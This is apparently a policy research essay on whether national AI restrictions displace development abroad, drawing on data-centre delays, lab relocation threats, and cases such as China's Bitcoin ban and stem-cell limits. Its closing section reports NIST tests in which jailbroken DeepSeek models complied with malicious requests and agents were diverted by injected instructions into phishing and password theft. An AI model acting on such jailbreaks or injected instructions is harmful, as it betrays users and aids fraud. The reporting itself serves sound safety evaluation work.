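Shortages of power and grid equipment delay data centres around the world, and Axios lists both among the reasons projects due in 2026 could be late. The queues for grid connections make the problem look larger than it is. By June, developers in Texas had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts, but SemiAnalysis estimates in Huxiu that about 311 of those will never become real capacity.

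A developer facing a full grid in Texas can go to another region or generate its own power, but a worldwide shortage of transformers affects every site. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, but one missing part can stop the whole project, according to the Tom's Hardware report reposted by Slashdot. Developers therefore have good reason to outbid hospitals, factories and each other for the part. When AI companies outbid other buyers, the shortage mostly delays those buyers' buildings.

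Shortages can also end sooner than expected. SemiAnalysis found that developers overcame the limited supply of large gas turbines far more easily than many people had feared early in the boom, when they thought the small number of manufacturers would hold back AI for years.

If chips become the scarcest input, refusing a site will hardly change the amount of AI computing in the world, because the chips intended for that site will go to another one. SemiAnalysis thought in October that the shortage could move from data centres to chips in 2027. By contrast, a shortage of chip packaging or memory delays nearly everyone who uses advanced chips, and they can't avoid it by building elsewhere.

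Power shortages affect countries unequally. China has roughly twice America's generating capacity, and its developers are short of chips rather than power. Delays to American sites therefore shorten America's lead, because they slow American developers and have almost no effect on Chinese developers, except where the Chinese developers learn from American models.

### How much time does the frontier lose?

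A rough upper limit follows from the growth rates used earlier. AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the capacity added during a year makes up 60% of the total at the end of it. With better methods included, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year. The calculation treats the delayed sites as if American developers could replace none of them:

| Capacity that misses the end of the year | Share of the year's additions | Share of total compute | Delay |
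|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 of 38 gigawatts (local bans so far) | 6% | 4% | about 1 week |
| 30 of 62 gigawatts (long pauses in every state that might impose one) | 48% | 29% | about 2 months |

The real delays should be shorter. Some of the 30 gigawatts would open on time, companies would rent capacity in other states, and a chip shortage at the end of the year would have left some buildings empty anyway. Companies would also make up most of the lost time once the sites opened. Still, a two-month delay is not negligible. It is well within the American lead over China of four to eight months, so it would postpone the frontier by nearly two months.

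The effect of a delay also depends on what the lost compute would have been used for. According to SemiAnalysis in the TBPN Digest, training still used most AI power at the start of 2026, but a company can choose what to cut, and the largest training run is the easiest to protect. Epoch AI expected one Microsoft campus to have twice the compute that the largest run would need two years on, so a developer could lose several other sites and still train its next model.

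Experiments have no such protection. When demand for OpenAI's new image generator exceeded its capacity in 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that the company had borrowed compute from its researchers and slowed some other features. One episode doesn't show that this is usual, but companies have an incentive to cut research first, because customers leave if a service stops working, while an experiment can wait a month. If companies usually do this, a shortage slows the discovery of new methods as well as the training of the next model, and delays frontier development more than the table implies.

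Alignment experiments compete with other AI work for chips, and permit delays don't reserve any for them. A month gained from a data-centre freeze in Texas would therefore help alignment researchers less than a month of a planned slowdown that set aside computing power for their work.

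## Do laboratories and researchers leave when rules tighten?

A developer that loses one data centre site can use another, but moving a whole laboratory means persuading its researchers to move too. No frontier developer seems to have moved its head office or main research abroad to escape stricter rules, though when governments propose such rules, companies often warn that they will leave. Developers have instead delayed product launches, and multinational companies that could not get visas for foreign staff have hired some people abroad. But the rules so far have been mild, so this record is weaker evidence of what companies would do if a country directly limited the training of AI models.

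### Threats in Europe and California

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told journalists that the company would try to comply but might have to pull out of Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The Decoder (2023) thought OpenAI would never have left a market of more than 500 million people to Google. OpenAI stayed, and that September it announced an office in Dublin.

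The remark may still have helped OpenAI. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials for lighter rules, and that some of its suggestions were included in the text. Officials who believe a threat to leave may weaken a law even if nobody leaves.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, drew louder warnings. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans before training and keep the ability to shut the models down. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Google told legislators California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against the bill. OpenAI wrote that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* cites unnamed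 sources saying that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices. If so, the pause was short, because the company rented another large building in the city that autumn.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

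No leading developer seems to have left California because of SB 53. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving as a last resort, but their concern was the state's scrutiny of the company's planned restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so the fact that developers stayed doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were unfounded.

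Companies sometimes move their head offices. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move theirs to Texas, citing a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. His AI company, xAI, kept its main offices in Palo Alto at the time. A company can move its head office in a few months while most of its researchers stay where they are.

### Late launches in Europe

Companies have often released AI products in the EU months after releasing them in the United States:

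| Product | United States | European Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | about 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | about 18 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

Rules explain only some of these gaps. Some products may have arrived late because companies introduce them in one country at a time. But Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy, and Meta had a dispute with the same regulator over training on Europeans' posts. In July 2024 Meta went further and said it would withhold from the EU its upcoming models that handled images as well as text, citing unpredictable rules. The licence for those models then excluded companies based in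 the EU.

European oversight did not weaken. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. But the delayed European launches did not slow frontier development. Customers elsewhere were already using the models while the developers worked on the next ones, and the companies lost at most some European revenue.

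### Manus leaves China

Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, did move. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. A few months later it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

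Manus probably did not leave China mainly to escape the country's AI rules. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had invested in the company that spring, and the US government discourages investment in Chinese AI. Because Manus ran largely on models from other developers, including Anthropic, its departure moved a popular product and a skilled team but no frontier research.

China's government began investigating almost as soon as Meta announced that it was buying Manus, and blocked the purchase the following spring on national security grounds. In early June, Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). Early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The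 Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Some users stood to lose data as a result (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

Manus had taken a few months to leave China, and the Chinese government took about eight months to undo the company's sale. Manus was legally based in Singapore, but the government presumably still had influence over people and investors with interests in China. If Manus becomes a Chinese joint venture, the government will have more control over it than before the sale. But that control concerns ownership and national security, and is little indication of whether anyone checks the product for safety.

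### Foreign offers to Anthropic

Anthropic had an unusual reason to consider leaving the United States in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for "all lawful purposes", while Amodei insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. *Pentagon Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) describes this as unprecedented for an American company. Because the government was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions, the company would not have been escaping safety rules by moving.

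Britain tried to benefit from Anthropic's dispute with the US over defence. National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* reports that officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a possible stock listing in both countries, to present to Amodei during a visit in late May. Anthropic had already announced a new London office with space for 800 people in mid-April. It had more than 200 staff in the city by then, about 60 of them safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). OpenAI had announced its first permanent London office shortly before, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Anthropic would probably have expanded in London without the dispute.

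In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, the company could not sort users of a shared service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" (Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Austria's digital minister urged the EU to explore "the strategic establishment" of Anthropic in Europe but didn't explain how. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

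Anthropic stayed in the United States. In October, after losing 2–1 before three judges, it asked a full US appeals court to reconsider the Pentagon's decision (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In November it sold shares on the American Nasdaq. British investors could take part through an online platform, and Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* reports that lawyers fear this route will give American companies less reason to list in London. American regulators therefore kept their full authority over the company, even though Britain gained office space and jobs.

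### Visa limits and hiring abroad

The best measurements of displaced research jobs come from studies of visa policy. H-1B visas let American companies hire skilled foreigners for up to six years, and Congress caps the number. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied what multinational companies did when they could not get enough visas. She linked visa records to government surveys of the same companies' staff abroad.

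Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with companies that had not, after the H-1B cap fell sharply in 2004. The heavy users increased employment at their foreign subsidiaries by 27% more than the others, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). She also studied 2007 and 2008, when applications exceeded the cap and the government distributed visas by lottery, so some companies got fewer visas than others by chance. She could measure each company's shortfall because companies file one application to show that they want a worker and a later one for the visa itself.

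Both methods showed that visa limits moved jobs abroad, mostly to China, India and Canada, and that the effect was strongest in research-intensive companies. In the latest version of the study, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa refusal, and companies that already had large operations in other countries hired 0.9. In the terms used for data centres, these are leakage rates of 40% and 90%.

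These rates leave out some of the displacement. Glennon counted jobs within the same company, but a worker refused a visa may join a foreign competitor or start a company. The study did not cover small companies without foreign offices. Most H-1B workers are not elite AI researchers, and a laboratory might follow such researchers to any country that would admit them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in China, so they would probably hire in places like London and Canada instead, under their usual safety practices.

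AI researchers are concentrated in two countries. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as a sample of roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2019, 59% of them worked in the United States and 11% in China. By 2022 the figures were 42% and 28%. China's share grew mainly because more researchers trained and stayed there, and few of those already in the United States left. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025.

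Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Immigration rules therefore work mostly by keeping new people out, and they affect frontier development slowly. They may also shorten the American lead, because some researchers who would have joined leading American developers will work for Chinese ones instead.

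### What keeps a laboratory in place

A frontier developer needs more money than most countries' investors can supply. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Companies can raise American money from abroad, but investors would want to know why a developer was leaving and whether its home government would let it go. In June, the US government showed that it could cut off most of Anthropic's foreign customers with one order. It could presumably also stop a departing company from taking its best models with it.

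Chips also make it hard for developers to leave America, because the developers' largest data centres are there and would take years to replace. A company could move its head office and keep using those data centres over the internet, but the American government would still control the hardware.

Researchers also prefer to work near each other. Glennon notes that most companies keep research close to headquarters even when they manufacture all over the world, because people pass on much of what they know in person. The same preference helps London's growing cluster of AI offices, where Google DeepMind and Meta are close to Anthropic's new site.

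Researchers are much more attached to a place than to an employer. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to accept. They stayed once the board reinstated him. If one company paused while others nearby continued, its researchers could change jobs without moving house. Under a rule that covered every developer in the country, researchers who still wanted to do the forbidden work would have to emigrate.

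### Rules on location and rules on sales

A developer can escape some rules by moving, such as those on building a data centre or employing a foreigner in a particular place, but moving doesn't help if a rule applies to everyone who sells there. Suppose complying with a rule costs a developer $50 million a year, moving costs $200 million once, and the market earns it $1 billion a year in profit. If the rule applies only to companies located there, moving pays for itself in four years. If it applies to everyone who sells there, the developer can avoid the $50 million only by leaving the market and giving up the $1 billion.

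When opponents of California's SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave the state, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving made no sense because the bill would have covered any company doing business there (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). SB 53 likewise covers developers based on their revenue and the computing power they use, not where they are located. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, and fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

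The strength of such a rule depends on the size of the market. A small country that made heavy demands would lose the product. A developer with few customers in the regulated market, such as a Chinese company that sells mostly at home, can also ignore the rule. A company can't fully withhold an open-weight model from a country, since people there can still download a copy from abroad.

For frontier models, though, the difference between developing a model and selling it matters more. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer can therefore train a dangerous model, use it internally to speed up its own research, and never offer it to Europeans. SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but it doesn't limit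 what they may train.

Companies have stayed under these laws partly because the laws hardly slow them down. A law strict enough to delay frontier development would give them a much stronger reason to leave. To keep them from leaving, it would have to make access to a large market depend on how a company trains and uses its models everywhere, including models it never sells.

### Companies that never start

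Counting departures misses founders who choose another country from the start or never start a company. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence for this objection from another field. It found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on the Google Play store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The law applies to anyone who serves Europeans, so moving to another country would not have helped the developers.

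Most app developers were small and had to comply from the start, but a new AI laboratory has years before the main duties of SB 53, California's AI safety law, apply to it. Those duties begin when a company has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains with very large amounts of computing power. Founders also go where they can find money and colleagues. Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, started Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in early 2025, when California was already debating new AI laws. Yann LeCun chose Paris for his company, AMI Labs, after leaving Meta, although the AI Act was by then in force. Strict rules have evidently not stopped well-funded laboratories from starting, though these few prominent cases don't show how many other founders gave up.

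New companies also need time to reach the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023, spent billions of dollars, and had a model close to the best in February 2025. If two years is about the fastest possible, a restriction of six months or a year would end before a laboratory founded elsewhere to escape it could catch up. A ten-year restriction would leave plenty of time, and the founders of the next frontier developer might well choose a country without the rule.

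## What happened when other activities were banned or paused in one country?

AI laws have been too mild to show how developers would respond to a strict one. Governments have restricted other activities more severely, and in several cases researchers measured how much of the stopped work resumed elsewhere. After China drove out its Bitcoin miners in 2021, the world's mining capacity recovered in about six months. American stem-cell research took until about 2007 to recover from the 2001 limits on federal funding. Heavy industry has hardly relocated in response to carbon prices.

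### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners use computers to compete at guessing numbers, and the first to find one that fits the rules receives new coins. The combined guessing speed of all the machines is called the hash rate, measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. Chinese authorities closed mines in a series of crackdowns in 2021 and banned mining completely that September, according to Forkast, a digital currency news site.

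According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the worldwide hash rate fell to a low of 57 exahashes a second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the crackdowns, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. If the recovery was steady, miners worldwide lost the equivalent of about two months of normal computing.

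The Cambridge researchers learn where the machines are from mining pools, whose members combine their guesses and share the coins. The figures below are in exahashes a second, and some of them follow from the percentages that the researchers published:

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 |
| China | 0 | 39.6 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 |
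| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Iran | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The United States gained most, with more than four times as much mining in January 2022 as a year earlier. Part of that growth would have happened anyway. American capacity was already rising quickly before the crackdowns, and China's share of the total had been falling for some time, as The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) points out. But the worldwide total would probably have passed 194 well before December if China had left its miners alone. Both problems make it impossible to calculate an exact leakage rate.

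Reported mining in China fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes in September, the month of the complete ban. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many miners never stopped and spent the summer disguising their location with foreign internet connections. Mining pools also reported sizeable mining in Germany and Ireland, where the Centre knows of hardly any. So some of the mining that appeared to move abroad never left China. The worldwide fall was real, though, because the total doesn't depend on where miners say they are.

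Many of the miners who did leave moved to Kazakhstan, which soon ran short of electricity. After power cuts in late 2021, its government raised taxes on mining and acted against unregistered operators. Johor similarly became more selective about the data centres that came after Singapore's pause.

Bitcoin's design encourages this kind of displacement. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing about every two weeks so that miners as a group earn roughly the same number of coins no matter how many machines are running. When half the machines stop, each of the others soon earns twice as many coins. China's ban therefore greatly raised the earnings of every miner outside China, and of those inside who kept mining in secret.

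Mining is the closest of these cases to AI, and its leakage is probably near the upper limit for AI. A mining machine needs only electricity, a shed and a slow internet connection, and it works just as well alone as among thousands. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips in constant communication, which are harder to house and to hide. Bitcoins are also identical wherever they are mined, whereas a customer who loses access to the best AI model has to accept a worse one. But AI developers have one advantage over miners, because they can rent chips already running in another country instead of shipping their own.

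### American money for stem-cell research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on some of the cell lines that already existed, since making new ones meant destroying embryos. The limits did not cover privately funded research. The Obama administration lifted them in March 2009.

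In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost. They chose 16 early papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference became important at the same time, but no policy restricted it. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each group of papers every year. If Americans fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

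By this measure, American stem-cell research ran 35% to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Leading universities recovered almost fully because they could raise money elsewhere. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work in separate rooms from government-funded research. Less prestigious institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001, then returned to the expected level.

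These estimates may exaggerate the loss, because Furman and colleagues measure American output against foreign output. An experiment that moves from Boston to London counts twice, as an American loss and as a foreign gain. American work was also already down by half in 2001, which was probably too soon for the rule itself to be the cause, since it came in August and papers usually take at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had been nervous since the election of 2000. If they are right, fear of a restriction can slow research before the restriction is imposed.

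Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant loss overall. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers they counted up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. The two results can both be true, because scientists published only 42 of those papers in the first five years after the discovery of the cells in 1998, so a bad start hardly affects the total for the whole period. State governments also stepped in, spending $250 million on the field in 2007 alone.

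The same data give a better test of a ban, because ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, restricted the research itself and not just its funding. These countries produced 28% of papers on other kinds of stem cells but only 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells. Countries with permissive rules produced 43% of the papers on other kinds and 54% of those on embryonic stem cells. Some scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. The shares can't show whether the world did less embryonic stem cell research in total, but they suggest that legal limits moved it to other countries more than funding limits did.

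A funding restriction like Bush's would barely affect frontier AI, because investors and customers pay for it. The German and Japanese restrictions are more like a law against training certain models. But a stem-cell laboratory can do important work on a few million dollars, so dozens of countries could take over from those that dropped out, while very few could replace a frontier AI developer.

### The pause on making viruses more dangerous

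In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The following January, 39 scientists, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Very little of this research probably moved elsewhere during the pause, because the field was small and the people who knew how to do the work had signed.

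The US government imposed a longer pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) counts 18 affected projects, seven of which later received exemptions, while Discover magazine counts 21. The government stopped contracted work but only asked scientists with grants to pause, according to ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness.

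Three years later, in December 2017, the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause. By then the government had held two international meetings, paid for a study of risks and benefits, and required a review of any project likely to create a highly contagious and deadly human virus. Reviewers had to ask whether the virus could plausibly cause a pandemic in any case, whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risk.

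Only four projects went through this review. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, two bird-flu projects from before the pause were approved with changes and funded in 2019, after a delay of more than four years. Their scientists had spent the frozen funds on safer research during the delay. A third project had its dangerous part removed, and the government refused to fund the fourth. Epstein doubts that the review caught everything it should have. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Either they misunderstood the definition or most of this work escaped review.

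Nobody has measured how much of the paused work other countries took over. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, found American authors on about 53% of papers about altered pathogens and Chinese authors on 21%. But those figures cover 2000 to 2022 as a whole and include research that weakens pathogens, so they can't be used to tell whether work moved abroad between 2014 and 2017. The pause also left gaps. American money kept supporting experiments with bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because the NIH judged that the pause didn't cover them. The NIH did require the institute to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

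In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced review with a ban on federal money for the most dangerous experiments. It also set stricter rules meant to prevent displacement. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in countries on a list of concern, and foreign laboratories elsewhere must meet American safety standards. Privately funded work remains legal, but institutions that take federal money must report such work every year. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

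The 2014 pause gave the government time to write rules, as supporters of an AI pause hope theirs would. It was easier to sustain than an AI pause would be because the experiments had no large market. A foreign laboratory that carried on gained little more than a publication, whereas an AI company that carries on while others pause can take their customers.

### Carbon prices

Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Economists worried that steel and cement makers would move to countries without such a charge. A review by Chen and colleagues showed that estimates of how much would move vary widely between models. Branger and Quirion combined 25 studies in 2014 and found that increases in emissions elsewhere would offset 5% to 25% of the cuts at home, with an average of 14%.

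Studies of what firms actually did have found less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of it in European manufacturers' trade, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) found none in data on where multinational companies produced their emissions. But Aichele and Felbermayr did find leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Countries with binding targets ended up importing about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them.

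The models and the measurements differ partly because they describe different policies. Modellers often assume a high carbon price that everyone pays, but European permits cost less than €10 a tonne for most of the years from 2012 to 2017, and the factories most likely to move abroad received many of theirs free. The measurements may also miss later moves, because a steelworks lasts for decades and a company that wants to leave may wait to build its next one abroad, long after a study has ended.

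Comparisons between firms also can't detect leakage through fuel prices, because when regulated firms burn less coal, it gets cheaper for firms in the comparison group too. In many models, this effect accounts for most leakage. Studies of whether AI companies have moved would similarly miss any increase in development elsewhere caused by cheaper chips.

### What makes leakage likely

Work moves fastest when its equipment is portable, other places welcome it, it needs few skilled people on site, and the product sells anywhere. Frontier AI needs two rows in the table, because its computing can move much more easily than its laboratories:

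| Activity | Portable equipment | Willing hosts | Skilled local staff | Product sells anywhere | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Yes | Many | Few | Yes | High, within about six months |
| Stem-cell research | Partly | Many | Essential | Yes, as publications | Partial, over several years |
| Dangerous virus research | No, needs secure laboratories | Some | Essential | Yes, but earns little | Unmeasured |
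| Steel and cement | No | Many | Many | Steel yes, cement less so | Low, at low carbon prices |
| Frontier AI computing | Chips yes, data centres no | Many | Few | Yes | High between American counties |
| Frontier AI laboratories | Not the main obstacle | Several | Essential | Yes | None clearly due to AI rules |

AI chips are about as portable as mining machines, and smugglers have moved many thousands of them. But the chips need a building and a power supply, and a large data center campus takes about two years to build. A developer that can't rent spare capacity will therefore take much longer to relocate than the miners did.

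It is easy to find a country to host one data centre, but much harder to find one for the whole American AI programme, which would overwhelm most countries' power supplies, as cryptocurrency miners leaving China overwhelmed Kazakhstan's. An American government that wanted to stop training could also refuse to license exports of new chips to the host country. China could have tried a similar restriction, since Chinese companies made most of the world's mining machines, but it let miners ship them abroad.

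A laboratory is harder to move abroad than a data centre because it needs skilled staff on site. Researchers can direct a training run on another continent from their desks, so a rule that covers only where the chips are is easy to avoid. If the rule also covers the researchers, they have to emigrate to avoid it. The stem-cell scientists mostly preferred to look for new money or a foreign co-author rather than emigrate.

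Companies sell AI products nearly everywhere over the internet, which makes leakage more likely. But governments can keep models out of their markets if the developers broke their rules, as long as they can find out how the models were trained. This would be harder with bitcoin, because buyers can't tell whether a coin was mined illegally.

Under a strict national law, most displacement might go to competitors already operating abroad rather than come from companies moving there. When China closed its Bitcoin mines, miners in Texas already had machines running and immediately earned more. Foreign AI developers likewise already have chips, staff and customers. If the United States banned frontier training, Chinese companies could replace only a fraction of the lost computing, since they have about a sixth as much. The leakage rate would be low, but the AI Futures Project's estimate implies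 that a Chinese developer would still catch up with the halted American companies in about a year.

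## Are the developers who gain from displacement less careful?

People who argue against slowing down alone usually assume that the developers who catch up would take fewer precautions. The published evidence supports this for Chinese companies and some American ones, compared with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though several Chinese companies became more careful in the autumn of 2026. But most of the evidence concerns what developers publish and how their models respond to tests, which is a poor guide to whether those developers could keep control of a dangerous system.

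### Grades for nine developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders test models before release and protect employees who report problems. An A is worth 4.0 points. These are the overall scores, with grades for four of the six categories:

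| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F |
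| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

A safety framework is a document stating which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published one.

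The three leading developers average 2.32 points and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the largest drop between consecutive companies in the ranking is from Google DeepMind to Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher than Meta and xAI in the current harms category, which includes harmful answers, privacy and past incidents.

The index favours companies that disclose a lot. A developer that tests thoroughly but tells nobody will look careless, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The experts did not grade Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model. The grades also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Gan's simulation, in which a racing follower made catastrophe more likely, assumed that the follower did half as much for safety as the leader. The index can't confirm or refute that figure.

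Leaders can also become less careful when followers get close. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason.

### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine models had them by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The total, about 95 models per company, must also include many minor versions, and the figures include no American companies for comparison. The launch-day count matters most for open-weight models,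 since a test that finds a problem after release comes too late to withhold the weights.

The count stops in mid-September 2026, just before several companies began to do more about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an 81-page safety report from Tencent on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese company to include outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing it in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed.

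Official attitudes have moved in the same direction. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In September 2026 the government added loss of control to its AI safety framework, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. The Chinese research institute CAICT also offers outside testing, but registration is voluntary (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

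Research is growing as well. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that most of the research groups are at universities. The papers are therefore weak evidence of what the companies do.

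### How the models respond to misuse

Testing a model directly avoids relying on what its developer chooses to publish. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model does not refuse it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

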